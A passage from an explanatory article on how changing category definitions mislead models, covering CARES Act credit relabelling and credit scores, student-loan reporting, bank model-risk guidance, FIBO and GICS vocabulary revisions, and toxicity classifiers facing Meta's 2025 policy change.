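Congress made such a change in March 2020 with the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law. Section 4021 covered borrowers whose lenders agreed to postpone or reduce their payments, an arrangement known as forbearance. If a borrower kept to the new terms, even terms that required no payment, the lender had to "report the credit obligation or account as current" (statute quoted in the law firm BCLP's *The CARES Act Modifications to FCRA Obligations on Furnishers of Credit Information*). The rule applied to relief granted from 31 January 2020 until 120 days after the end of the national emergency (Sandler and Ricks, 2020, *The Early Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Consumer Credit*).

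Other sections of the Act created much of the relief. Borrowers with federally backed mortgages, about 62% of the market, could ask for a pause of up to 180 days and then extend it to 360. The government suspended payments on the student loans it held, and lenders had to report as current all of those loans that were not in default. Lenders chose what relief to offer on car loans and credit cards.

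"Current" had meant that a borrower was paying on schedule. During payment relief, it also covered borrowers who were paying nothing with their lender's consent. The label was still correct about the contract, since a borrower with an agreed pause hasn't broken any terms. But a lender who uses it to judge whether someone can afford their debts needs to know whether they are making payments. Before the pandemic, borrowers were rarely current without paying. Sandler and Ricks found that only 0.1% of first mortgages had shown a balance with no payment due at any point between January 2019 and February 2020. By June 2020, about 6% did.

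Lenders also went further than section 4021 required. Under the Act, an account that was already delinquent kept that status. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2022) notes that it could become current only if the borrower caught up. *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, reports that about 8% of the mortgages that entered relief by May 2020 were delinquent beforehand. Most of these then appeared as current, some after a payment and some without one, while about 30% stayed delinquent. The difference seems to have depended on which company collected the payments, so two borrowers in the same position could have different labels.

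The same loan could have two labels at once, because these companies still reported such loans to mortgage investors as delinquent. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, counted 40.7% of its mortgages that entered relief as 90 or more days delinquent seven months later, according to its *Mortgage Forbearance and Performance during the Early Months of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). About half were up to date.

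### What happened to scores

US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, yet the mean household credit score, previously flat at around 712, was seven points higher by September. Kowalik and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston investigated whether unpaid loans recorded as current explained the rise. Credit files often don't show payment relief, so the researchers looked for mortgages whose status was current but whose balance hadn't fallen in three months. In September 2020, 5.2% of households with one mortgage had such a loan, as did about 10% of those in the lowest quarter of credit scores.

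They then followed households that stopped paying in March and still weren't paying in September. In the lowest quarter of scores, these households' scores grew only 4.8 points less than those of households that paid throughout, and in the highest quarter, only 1.5 points less. A first quarter of missed mortgage payments lowered a household's score by about one point under relief in 2020, compared with 11 to 14 points in 2019.

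Borrowers whose status changed from delinquent to current saw their credit scores rise by 48 points on average, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Following Borrowers through Forbearance* (2020). Scores didn't change for borrowers who were already current when they entered relief. The gains reflect the new status in the credit file, whether or not the borrower's finances had improved.

Dettling and Lambie-Hanson (2021), in *Why is the Default Rate So Low?*, tried to undo the relabelling by counting borrowers who were delinquent or in relief as one group. Recorded delinquency on mortgages and car loans fell during 2020, but this combined share rose and fell with unemployment, as delinquency had in the previous recession. The combined share overstates hardship somewhat, because in each month after June 2020 between 30% and 40% of borrowers in mortgage relief made their payment anyway.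 Even so, it is good evidence that the relabelling caused much of the apparent break from the usual pattern.

Some of the improvement was real. The government sent out stimulus payments and raised unemployment benefits above most unemployed workers' old wages. Dettling and Lambie-Hanson compared places by how much of local income this support replaced. Where support was one standard deviation more generous, the combined share of loans that were delinquent or in relief was about 2 percentage points lower, a difference of roughly a quarter of the average. Moving a loan from "delinquent" to "in relief" doesn't change the combined share, so relabelling can't explain that difference, although the researchers caution that it is a correlation. Mortgage borrowers also reduced their credit card balances in the year to March 2021, by 23% among those who had taken relief and 15% among the rest.

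Researchers within the Federal Reserve System disagree about how much each cause contributed. In the Boston data, a fall of 10 percentage points in card utilisation was associated with a rise of 9 points in the score, and falling utilisation accounted for 30% to 45% of the increase in the second quarter of 2020. Kowalik and colleagues estimated a much smaller contribution from mortgage relief. Fewer than 2% of all households were in relief and not paying, and the rule spared each of them a drop of about 13 points, which comes to 0.26 of the 4.4 points that the mean score gained between March and June. But Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) at the Federal Reserve Board concluded in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* that the Act's relief provisions "largely" drove the movement of borrowers out of the subprime group (scores below 620).

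The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The Boston calculation covers only mortgage holders who were up to date before the pandemic. It leaves out student loans and delinquent accounts that became current, where scores jumped most, so it understates the total effect of relabelling. Goodman and colleagues focus on borrowers with the lowest scores, who often have such accounts. Their evidence is when scores rose and which types of debt saw the largest falls in delinquency. Relief may largely explain the rise for subprime borrowers, as they conclude, but they don't estimate its share and the claim remains unproven.

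Lenders appear to have been wary of the higher scores. Goodman and colleagues found that among people in the lowest quarter of scores, the share of credit applicants who obtained a new account fell sharply early in the pandemic and stayed low.

### What a model learns from the records

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 borrowers, 80 of whom aren't paying. The lender records 60 of these as current because they have payment relief. Its files therefore show 20 delinquent borrowers, a rate of 2%, although 8% aren't paying.

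A model trained on these files will predict an average risk of about 2%. The prediction will match test files from the same period, because they contain the same relabelling. The model is well calibrated to the recorded category but underestimates actual non-payment by a factor of four. If the relief ends and the same 80 people still can't pay, the recorded rate will rise to 8% without any change in their behaviour.

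Whether the model still ranks borrowers correctly depends on who receives the relief. For example, half the borrowers might have federally backed mortgages and a legal right to pause payments, while the other half can do so only if their lender agrees.

| | Not paying | Recorded as delinquent, relief spread evenly | Recorded as delinquent, relief mostly for backed loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with backed loans | 60 (12%) | 15 (3%) | 5 (1%) |
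| 500 with other loans | 20 (4%) | 5 (1%) | 15 (3%) |
| All 1,000 | 80 (8%) | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |

If relief reaches three-quarters of the non-payers in each group, the recorded risks are a quarter of the real ones, but borrowers with backed loans still look three times as risky as the others. The lender could correct this model by multiplying its predictions by four. If relief instead reaches 55 of the 60 non-payers with backed loans and only 5 of the 20 without, the model predicts that the riskier group is safer. Multiplying by four then corrects the average prediction but still ranks the groups in the wrong order.

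A model trained before the relief has a different problem, with its inputs. In its training data, borrowers recorded as current were making payments. Of the 980 borrowers now recorded as current, 60 (about 6%) aren't paying, and the model scores them as if they were.

### The population stability index

Labels take up to two years to arrive, so lenders also monitor the scores themselves. A common tool is the population stability index, which compares the share of borrowers in each score band at two dates. If e is a band's old share and a its new one, the index is the sum over all bands of

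(a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose the shares in the low, middle and high bands move from 20%, 50% and 30% to 10%, 45% and 45%.

| Band | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.405 | 0.061 |

The total is about 0.135. The two factors in each row always have the same sign, so every band whose share changes adds to the index. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 should be investigated, and anything higher is a major shift. Swapping the old and new shares gives the same total, so the index doesn't show whether scores rose or fell.

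The formula also can't be used to tell why the scores changed, because it contains only shares of scores and no information about repayment. The borrowers in this example may have used stimulus payments to clear their card debts, in which case they are safer than before. Or perhaps nobody's finances improved, and lenders started to record delinquent accounts as current. The result is 0.135 in both cases if the same numbers of people move between the same bands.

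The index responds to relabelling only because past delinquency is an input to the score. It would have stayed at zero for the message filter described earlier, where only the labels changed. To tell the two histories apart, an analyst needs a record that the reporting rule didn't affect, such as the loan balances that Kowalik and colleagues used or the reports that went to mortgage investors.

The index can also stay low while relabelling changes some people's scores a lot. The subprime share of student-loan borrowers fell from 36.3% in 2019 to 28.3% in 2024, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025). With two bands, subprime and everyone else, the index is about 0.03. Finer bands could raise this figure but not lower it. Yet over the same five years, the median score of borrowers who had been delinquent in 2019 rose by 103 points.

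### Student loans return to the record

Student loan delinquency is a category that regained its old meaning after payment relief ended. Payments on federal student loans stopped for 43 months, until September 2023. For the following year, payments were due, but the government kept missed ones off credit reports. New delinquencies first appeared on credit reports in the first quarter of 2025.

In 2020, every delinquent federal student loan that wasn't in default was marked current, and those borrowers' median credit score rose from 501 to 575 within a year. In late 2022, the Fresh Start programme marked the defaulted loans as current too. A developer who trained a model on borrowers from 2021 or 2022 to predict delinquency over two years would have found almost no federal student-loan delinquency in the labels, and the model would have learned that these loans rarely become delinquent.

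Economists at the New York Fed estimated from Education Department records that 15.6% of student-loan balances were more than 30 days late by the end of September 2024, a higher share than before the pandemic. These balances were owed by 9.7 million people. Credit files, however, showed a delinquency rate below 1%. The estimate had a false dip in mid-2024 because the department was resetting loans to current once they passed 90 days late.

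When reporting resumed, the recorded student loan delinquency rate rose from below 1% of balances to nearly 8% in one quarter (Liberty Street Economics, *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble*, 2025). More than 2.2 million newly delinquent borrowers lost over 100 points from their credit scores, and more than a million of them lost at least 150. The average loss was 177 points for borrowers who had started above 720 and 74 points for those who had started below 620.

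These losses were close to what the New York Fed's economists had predicted from delinquencies in 2016–2019, when borrowers with scores of 760 or more lost 171 points and those below 620 lost 87. A recorded delinquency lowered scores about as much as it had before the pandemic, but during payment relief delinquencies had not been recorded in borrowers' credit files.

The jump in the recorded rate is therefore a poor measure of how much borrowers' finances worsened in early 2025. In the first quarter of 2020, 14.4% of student-loan borrowers were seriously behind or in default, compared with 13.7% five years later. The newer figure somewhat understates the strain on borrowers, because more than 20 million federal borrowers weren't in repayment then. Nearly one in four federal borrowers with a payment due was behind.

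Later records confirm that many of these people were in financial difficulty. A federal student loan goes into default after 270 days of missed payments. About 3.6 million borrowers defaulted between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Their average credit score had fallen from 567 in the third quarter of 2024 to 476 at the end of 2025, and 56% of those with a credit card were behind on at least one. About three-quarters had not been behind on a student loan in 2019, so a lender couldn't have identified most of them from their last pre-pause records.

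The first wave of serious student-loan delinquencies may have passed. Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, reports that 10.9% of student-loan balances were at least 90 days late in the third quarter of 2026, but that the rate at which balances became seriously delinquent had dropped from 14.26% to 7.72%. Another wave is possible because about 7 million borrowers in a discontinued repayment plan had not yet resumed payments in the spring.

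Changes in how credit data are recorded still complicate such comparisons. The New York Fed switched its charts from the Equifax score to a competitor, VantageScore 4.0, in May 2026. The share of consumers with a debt in collections has fallen from about 30% before the pandemic to 24%, but a researcher quoted in Bloomberg's *US Household Delinquencies Rise Slightly, NY Fed Report Shows* attributes part of the drop to delays in reporting collections to credit bureaus.

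### What bank supervisors expect

SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter from April 2011, was the main US guidance on supervising bank models until 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation then replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical models and machine learning, including credit scores, but not generative or agentic AI. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including those two kinds.

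Two parts of the guidance are relevant when a category's meaning changes. In ongoing monitoring, a bank evaluates whether a model still performs as expected, given possible changes in products, clients, market conditions and "data relevance". In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's output with "corresponding real-world outcomes". If output and outcomes keep diverging beyond the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The regulators let the bank choose the statistics and thresholds. They say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

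Outcomes analysis would catch relabelled loans only if the bank took "real-world" outcomes to mean payments received, rather than recorded loan status. The hypothetical lender would find nothing to correct if it compared a predicted 2% with a recorded 2%. A bank can check payments on its own loans because it has the accounts. But a score bought from a bureau also draws on what other lenders reported, and for those loans the bank can see the status "current" but not the payments. The regulators expect banks to monitor purchased models too, but acknowledge that a vendor may not disclose the code, data or method.

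## Market sectors and financial vocabularies

A bank that reads the status "current" in another lender's data has to trust that both mean the same thing by it. Data managers try to ensure this by publishing an ontology, which defines each category and states how categories are related, such as "a mortgage is a kind of loan". A firm maps its data to the ontology by recording which category each column in its databases holds. If one department writes "client" and another writes "customer", both columns can be mapped to the same category so that a program can combine them.

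The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, asks for something similar in BCBS 239, its 2013 standard on collecting and reporting risk data. Chen (2021), in *Ontology drift is a challenge for explainable data governance*, quotes its call for "integrated data taxonomies and architecture across the banking group" and for single identifiers or uniform names for customers and accounts. Without these, a bank whose branches record one borrower under three names can't easily add up what it would lose if that borrower failed. The standard lets a bank use several data models if it reconciles them automatically.

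Firms have to reconcile financial vocabularies more than once, because the published ones keep changing. Chen lists nine that matter to financial firms, each with its own update schedule. For example, the vocabulary for international accounting standards changes every year, and the Financial Industry Business Ontology (FIBO) changes every quarter.

### Counting changes in FIBO

FIBO is a machine-readable model of financial terms and their relationships, published by a trade association, the EDM Council. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) calls it the de facto standard in finance for ontologies written in OWL, a language for formal definitions. Chen, who worked in JPMorgan's AI research group, counted its classes, as OWL calls categories, in every quarterly release from the first production-ready one in 2017 to early 2021. These are some of the quarters:

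| Quarter | Classes | Added | Removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Q3 | 3,921 | | | |
| 2018 Q4 | 4,096 | 429 | 472 | 22.0% |
| 2019 Q1 | 4,102 | 49 | 43 | 2.2% |
| 2019 Q4 | 3,801 | 22 | 173 | 5.1% |
| 2020 Q1 | 3,094 | 173 | 880 | 34.0% |
| 2021 Q1 | 2,960 | 454 | 265 | 24.3% |

The largest change between releases was 34.0%, with 173 classes added and 880 removed. Chen divides these 1,053 changes by the 3,094 classes in the new release; dividing by the 3,801 in the previous release gives 27.7%. The removals matter most to a firm that has already mapped its data to FIBO, because it lost 23.2% of the classes it might have used (880 of 3,801). Over the whole period the total fell by only 961, but this is the net result of 2,458 additions and 3,419 removals.

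The count may overstate how much the concepts changed. If Chen matched classes by name, a renamed class counts as both an addition and a removal. But renaming can't explain most of the changes in the first quarter of 2020. Even if all 173 new classes were old ones with new names, another 707 had disappeared.

Some classes may have moved elsewhere. The EDM Council's *FIBO Release Notes* (2019) report that in the second quarter of 2019 the maintainers moved content out of obsolete parts of FIBO and then deleted those parts. In late 2023, the EDM Council similarly removed elements that the shared OMG Commons Ontology Library had replaced. A firm that used those elements has to update its links, but the concepts still exist.

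A count of additions and removals also misses any class that keeps its name but gets a new definition. The EDM Council's *Q2 2024 Release Notes* (2024) record a revised definition of "investor", which now has a subclass relation with "contract party". If every investor is now a contract party, a search for contract parties returns investors too. This revision doesn't change the number of classes, so it would add nothing to Chen's percentage.

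The reorganisation has continued. According to an unofficial copy of the EDM Council's *Q4 2025 Release Notes*, the maintainers moved and redefined some roles, mostly in the part of FIBO about investment funds, and removed others because experts said few people used the terms. The notes don't give totals, so they can't show whether the pace has slowed since 2021.

### Companies that changed sector

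Stock market sectors change less often than FIBO, but a single revision can affect some of the world's largest companies. The most widely known scheme is the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), which the index providers MSCI and S&P Dow Jones Indices created in 1999. It has four levels, from sectors down to sub-industries, and each company belongs to one sub-industry based on its main business. The number of sub-industries has grown from 123 to 163, according to the providers' *2026 GICS Consultation* (2026). The codes are nested, so the first two digits of the code for Semiconductors, 45301020, stand for Information Technology.

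In November 2017, S&P Dow Jones Indices and MSCI (2017) announced that they would broaden the Telecommunication Services sector and rename it Communication Services, because telephone, media and internet companies were converging. They moved Alphabet and Facebook there from Information Technology, and Netflix and Comcast from Consumer Discretionary (S&P Dow Jones Indices and MSCI, 2018).

The change took effect on different dates. S&P applied it to its own indices on 24 September 2018 (Gunzberg, 2018, *Before & After The Sector Shakeup In The S&P 500*). GICS Direct, the providers' data service, followed after trading closed on 28 September. MSCI scheduled the change to its indices for its November review, at the close of 30 November (MSCI, 2018). In October 2018, Alphabet was therefore a communication company in S&P's indices and a technology company in MSCI's.

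Another large revision took effect after trading on 17 March 2023. It moved Visa and Mastercard from Information Technology to Financials, and Target from Consumer Discretionary to Consumer Staples, as S&P Dow Jones Indices (2023) had announced. Marquette Associates' *GICS Reclassifies Away From Tech, Again* shows that between that Friday and the following Monday, the sector weight of Information Technology fell from 29.02% to 25.76%, while that of Financials rose from 10.28% to 13.02%.

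Amazon stayed in its sector but lost its sub-industry, Internet & Direct Marketing Retail. The providers had widened that class in 2018 to include online marketplaces such as eBay and Alibaba. Less than five years later, they abolished it and began to classify retailers by the goods they sold, because retailers were selling both online and in shops.

### A model with "sector" as an input

A made-up market shows how such a revision affects a model. It has 10 telephone companies, 40 internet companies and 60 other technology companies. Each year, 10% of the telephone companies, 50% of the internet companies and 30% of the others suffer a large fall in their share price. The internet companies belong to Technology until the revision moves them to Communication. The model's only input is a company's sector, and it predicts that sector's average risk.

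Under the old codes, Communication contains only the telephone companies and has a risk of 10%, while Technology has a risk of 38%. Under the new codes, the risk is 42% for Communication and 30% for Technology. The table shows how the model's predictions after the revision depend on which codes the firm used. The mixed history has one year under each set of codes.

| | Actual risk | Trained on old codes, used with new | Old codes throughout | History recoded, new codes throughout | Trained on mixed codes, used with new |
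|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 10% | 10% | 10% | 42% | 37% |
| Internet | 50% | 10% | 38% | 42% | 37% |
| Other technology | 30% | 38% | 38% | 30% | 35% |

The worst error comes from training a model on historical data labeled under the old classification and then giving it companies labeled under the new one. The model scores internet companies as if they were telephone companies and underestimates their risk by a factor of five. A simple check for unknown codes would miss this error because the code is the same and only the companies assigned to it have changed. Such a check could have caught the change at the Boston hospital, where the new diagnosis codes were absent from the training data.

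With a mixed history, the model averages two different groups of companies under one name. It predicts 37% for one sector and 35% for the other, so the sector barely changes its prediction.

Using either the new or the old codes consistently avoids these problems, but each choice has a drawback. Recoding the history gives the right average for each sector, but it puts telephone companies' risk at four times its actual level because they share a category with internet companies. Keeping the old codes throughout preserves the low risk estimate for telephone companies, but the firm has to classify every newly listed company itself because the providers no longer assign those codes.

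Recoding also brings hindsight into historical tests. Gunzberg calculated what the S&P 500's Communication Services sector would have returned if its 2018 members had been in it all along. Over ten years, its share prices would have risen by 15.8% a year, 12.29 percentage points more than those of the actual telecommunications sector. Nobody could have bought that sector in 2008, because the providers chose its members after companies such as Alphabet and Netflix had become large. Gunzberg labels the result hypothetical and advises caution.

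The two sectors were very different investments. When the members changed, the price-to-earnings ratio rose from 7.7 to 21 and the dividend yield fell from 6% to 1.1%. A trading rule tested on recoded history would get credit for choices that the index providers made later. Testing requires the code each company had on each date, but training usually works better with one version of the codes throughout, so a firm that does both should store both sets of codes.

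### Versions, mappings and splits

Unlike a clinician's habits or a lender's unwritten practice, a published vocabulary can have numbered versions, so users can record which version each piece of data follows. *Herculean* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, does this with company accounts. It pairs each filing with the release of the US accounting vocabulary that the filing cites, for 2020 to 2024, and keeps each year's definitions separate even where the names are the same.

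A version number helps only if everyone uses it for the same file. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) compared two copies of version 4 of the Information Exchange Standard, a vocabulary for sharing data. One was the official 4.3.1 release and the other came with an extension for buildings. The second copy had 26 classes missing from the release and lacked 18 of the release's classes. Keeping a copy of the vocabulary with the data is safer than recording only "version 4".

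To compare data across versions, users need a table that maps each old category to its successor. S&P Dow Jones Indices and MSCI's *Revisions to the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS) Structure Effective March, 2023* (2022) provides most of the information for this table by listing new, renamed and discontinued codes. Some entries are easy to map, such as "Airlines", which became "Passenger Airlines" and kept its code.

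A program can't build the table by matching names or codes alone. The code 601010 once covered all equity real estate investment trusts, which are companies that own and rent out property. It now covers only the diversified ones, so matching by code would put an owner of office buildings in the wrong industry. "Data Processing & Outsourced Services" kept its name but moved from Information Technology to Industrials with a new definition, so matching by name would put Visa's old records in a class for call centres and back-office work.

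The providers split the old data-processing class four ways, so a company's new class can't be determined from its old code alone. Payment companies went to Financials, payroll companies to employment services, travel-related companies to hotels and cruise lines, and the rest to the new class that kept the old name.

Trucking is a simpler case of the same problem. In 2023 the category split into cargo and passenger transport, which includes taxis and ride-sharing. An analyst can reclassify a listed company's old record by looking up what the company does, provided its business hasn't changed since the date of the record. But suppose a bank has 1,000 old loans marked only "Trucking" and knows that 80% of the borrowers carried cargo. If it marks them all as cargo, 200 are wrong. If it assigns 80% to cargo at random, the totals are right, but about 320 loans are wrong, half of them cargo loans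 marked as passenger transport and half the reverse.

The bank could instead use the broader industry, Ground Transportation, which contains both classes. This would be accurate, but the industry also includes railways, and using it loses the distinction that the revision introduced. To recover the distinction for each loan, the bank would need information that the code left out, from a source such as the original application.

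More splits may follow. In its *Consultation on Potential Changes to the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS) Structure* (2026), S&P Dow Jones Indices asked investors whether to separate semiconductor manufacturing services from other semiconductor companies. A firm that starts recording this distinction before a split can correctly map its own data to the new categories afterwards.

### Predicting and detecting changes

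Users could also prepare for a revision if they knew which classes it would affect. Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues trained classifiers to predict this from a vocabulary's earlier versions, using inputs such as each class's number of subclasses, sibling classes and members. The researchers collected 139 series of versions, including those of the occupations in Dutch historical censuses and the categories of DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

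They report F-measures of 0.84, 0.93 and 0.79 on test data. The F-measure, which has a maximum of 1, combines precision with recall, the share of relevant cases that a classifier finds. The detailed results are weaker. For an unseen release of DBpedia, the average F-measure was 0.67 and the AUC only 0.58. Across 134 other web vocabularies, cross-validation gave an average F-measure of 0.922 but an AUC of 0.566. A classifier can get a high F-measure with a low AUC by predicting the more common outcome almost every time, which is little help in finding the classes that will change.

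Predictions were better for vocabularies with a long history and worse for some census versions that were, according to historical research, major revisions made almost from scratch. FIBO's quarter with 880 removals would probably be hard to predict too. Prediction is hardly necessary for GICS, because its providers announced the 2018 revision ten months ahead and the 2023 revision almost a year ahead.

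In *Learning from Ontology Streams with Semantic Concept Drift*, Lécué, Chen and colleagues (2017) look for drift in the data instead. An ontology stream is a series of data snapshots that share one fixed set of definitions. In their example, a bus road with long travel times is "disrupted" and one with acceptable times is "cleared", and a travel time can't be both long and acceptable. A program applies these rules to each snapshot and estimates the probability of "disrupted" from the share of earlier snapshots when the road was disrupted. It reports drift when that probability changes by more than a chosen amount between consecutive snapshots and the new facts contradict earlier ones.

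The program then weights past snapshots in training by how well they agree with one another. For forecasts six hours ahead using all the data sources, this raised accuracy from 0.659 to 0.921 for bus delays in Dublin and from 0.501 to 0.611 for air quality in Beijing. The average improvement over all the forecasts was 26.6%. These gains are large, but the evidence comes from two cities.

The method can't detect revised definitions because it assumes that definitions never change. If someone lowered the travel time that counts as "long", more roads would become disrupted without any change in traffic, and the program would treat this as a change on the roads. Similarly, if a rule allowed each company only one sector, Alphabet's move to Communication Services would contradict the earlier snapshots and could trigger an alert. An analyst would still need the providers' announcement to know that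 Alphabet's business hadn't changed.

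## Toxicity classifiers and changing content rules

Social media companies publish rules about abusive posts, and toxicity classifiers do much of the work of applying them to new posts. A classifier takes a text and returns a score or a verdict such as "hateful". The platform may then remove the post, hide it or send it to a human moderator.

### From a written policy to a label

The category "hateful" comes from a written policy and from the people who apply it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Traditionally, a company turns its policy into guidelines, annotators use them to label thousands of posts, and developers train a classifier on the labels. The classifier is never given the policy itself, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*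 (2025) points out. It infers the boundary from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

The classifier therefore learns the annotators' boundary, which may not be the published one. Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service's annotation scheme accepted either condition alone. A rude joke that was unlikely to make anyone leave could count as toxic in the training data without meeting the public definition.

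The Independent reports that Meta's published policy text summarises far more detailed rules, which the company usually keeps secret. Even people who work from the same text disagree about some posts. When two members of Majumdar's team independently labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third researcher settled the disagreements.

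### New meanings under an unchanged rule

A classifier can become outdated because the language changes or because the rule does. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. A post that calls someone a gammon can start to break a rule against insults even though the rule hasn't changed. A post can also stop breaking the rule, when members of a group reclaim a slur and use it for themselves.

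A newly coined insult first appears as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs. When a familiar word gains a new meaning, as "gammon" did when it became an insult in Britain, the change is concept drift. Relabelling old posts helps to distinguish this from a change of rule, because a new rule can change an old post's label, while an old post about having gammon for dinner is still harmless after the word becomes an insult.

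Researchers measure the effect of changing language by training a classifier on posts from one period and testing it on posts from another. *HALTT* (2026) summarises earlier studies by Florio and colleagues (2020) and Loureiro and colleagues (2022), which found that performance dropped sharply on posts far from the training period. Models trained on newer posts can also do poorly on older ones. *ParsHate* (2026) trained a model on Persian posts from 2020 to early 2023 and tested it on posts from each year between 2013 and 2022. Training on all the years together gave steadier results and reduced the drop in performance on the earliest posts.

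Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, covering 2017 to 2022. They prompted most of the models without training them on the task. The table gives F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, for four of the models.

| Model | Hateful posts, 2017 | Hateful posts, 2022 | Non-hateful posts, 2017 | Non-hateful posts, 2022 |
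|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Perspective API | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| FLAN-T5-small | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Most models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising non-hateful ones. The researchers suggest that the models rely too much on older word associations, such as "gammon" meaning ham.

The scores suggest a simpler cause for much of the decline. FLAN-T5-small never correctly identified a hateful post, apparently because it marked every post as non-hateful. Such a model's F1 on non-hateful posts is 2p/(1 + p), where p is their share of the sample. FLAN-T5-small's F1 on these posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which implies that p rose from about 50% to 71% and that hateful posts fell from half the sample to about 30%. F1 on a category tends to drop when the category becomes rarer, because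 correct detections fall relative to false alarms.

GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of non-hateful posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 30% to 36%. Even if neither rate had changed, its F1 on hateful posts would have dropped from 0.76 to about 0.64. The 2017 scores also seem to be based on only about 120 posts. The models' known training cutoffs were in 2021 or later, so the test is weak evidence of how they would handle language from after their training.

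### Meta's rule change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and renamed the category "hateful conduct" (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). The current text and change log of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy show several new permissions. Users may now call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. They may argue for keeping people out of military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender, or because of their sexual orientation if the argument is religious. An exception that let users call for single-sex health and support groups now also covers toilets, sports and some schools.

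Meta also deleted some prohibitions, such as those on saying that a protected group doesn't exist and on directing expressions such as "I hate" at such a group. Deleting a prohibition from the public text doesn't always make the content permissible. The Independent notes that a comparison of Black people to farm equipment moved from one list of banned content to another. Fortune (2025) reports that Holocaust denial and Blackface remain banned.

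The earlier policy banned generalisations about a protected group's mental health, including posts that called gay people mentally ill. The revised policy allows those posts but still bans the same claim about a religious group.

Suppose a classifier trained before the change flags 1,000 posts that call a protected group mentally ill. In 600 of them, the group is defined by gender or sexual orientation, and in the other 400 by religion or nationality. All 1,000 posts broke the earlier policy, but only 400 break the new one. The classifier's precision on these posts falls from 100% to 40%, even though the posts are the same.

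Raising the threshold for a flag won't fix this. The old labels didn't train the classifier to score the two kinds of post differently, so a threshold high enough to clear the 600 permitted posts would probably clear most of the 400 banned ones too. The hypothetical lender could correct its predictions with a single multiplication when payment relief was spread evenly. Here, the change affects only some of the posts that the classifier treats as alike, so the classifier has to learn to tell them apart.

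Annotators wouldn't need to relabel the whole archive to teach the classifier that distinction. They could review only the posts that a changed clause affects, provided the archive records which clause each post broke. If it records only "violation", someone has to find those posts first. Some will keep their old label for another reason, such as a slur in the same sentence.

The old labels also remain useful for some purposes. A researcher tracking hostility towards gay people over time needs a constant definition, and a statement doesn't become less hostile because Meta now permits it.

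### Criteria that change during labelling

A standard can also change without anyone deciding to revise the policy. Shankar and colleagues (2024) described this as "criteria drift" in people evaluating language model outputs. The evaluators needed criteria to grade the outputs, but reading the outputs led them to change their criteria. An annotator might start by marking every insult as a violation and decide after 50 posts that insults between friends don't count. Unless the annotator relabels the first 50, the data will contain two standards under one name, with no record of when the standard changed.

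One response is to restrict the annotators' discretion. In an audit for *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image moderation, annotators had to judge each image only by the supplied policy text, not by their own preferences or a general idea of safety. They still found some images easy to misjudge when a small clause changed the right answer. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) cites a proposal by Hong and colleagues to lock an evaluation rubric into an executable specification. The proposal was meant to stop variations in wording from affecting verdicts, but it could also prevent criteria drift. But evaluators often revise a standard because they have found a case it handles badly, and a locked rubric would preserve the mistake.

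### The Perspective API and other changing instruments

Researchers often measure toxicity with a classifier that another organisation runs, and that classifier can change too. One such classifier, Perspective, has scored texts for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 since 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter the models' training text in 29.

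Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers to select or publishing a log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language justified updates, but the lack of documentation made scores from different dates hard to compare.

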